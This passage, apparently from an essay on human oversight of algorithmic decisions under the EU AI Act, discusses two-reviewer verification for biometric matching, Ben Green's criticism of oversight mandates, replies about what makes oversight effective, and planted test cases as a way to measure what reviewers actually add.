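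For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the law sets a fixed rule for combining verdicts. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with exceptions for some law enforcement, migration, border and asylum uses. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 1%. The rule protects less if the two people tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, both will confirm 5.5%.

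### Green's criticism and the replies

Ben Green (2021) argues that laws requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. He contends that people often can't provide the oversight these laws require, and that their presence still makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and helps vendors and agencies escape responsibility for its harms. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case democratically before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

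One reply is that the law can require effective oversight instead of a human presence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that well-run oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than a rule that puts a person into every decision, but concedes that effectiveness is hard to define when nobody knows what counts as safe enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as reducing the occurrence and severity of harms, including harms that human intervention introduces. By that definition, even a diligent reviewer isn't providing effective oversight if they release too many dangerous actions.

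These replies answer Green's objection only if someone tests whether the oversight works. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act requires providers to make people aware of automation bias, but doesn't adequately address how design and the working context cause it. The paper also finds that this duty will be hard to enforce. A provider could warn reviewers about over-reliance and still leave them with 28 seconds per case.

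Paired data and planted cases could help to meet Green's demand for evidence by showing what reviewers add at the relevant cost ratio. A poor result wouldn't by itself show that the agency should abandon the algorithm, because review also adds nothing where the algorithm's output already settles the decision. But if the algorithm is acceptable only because a person is supposed to catch its errors, and tests show that the person doesn't, the agency has lost its justification for using it.
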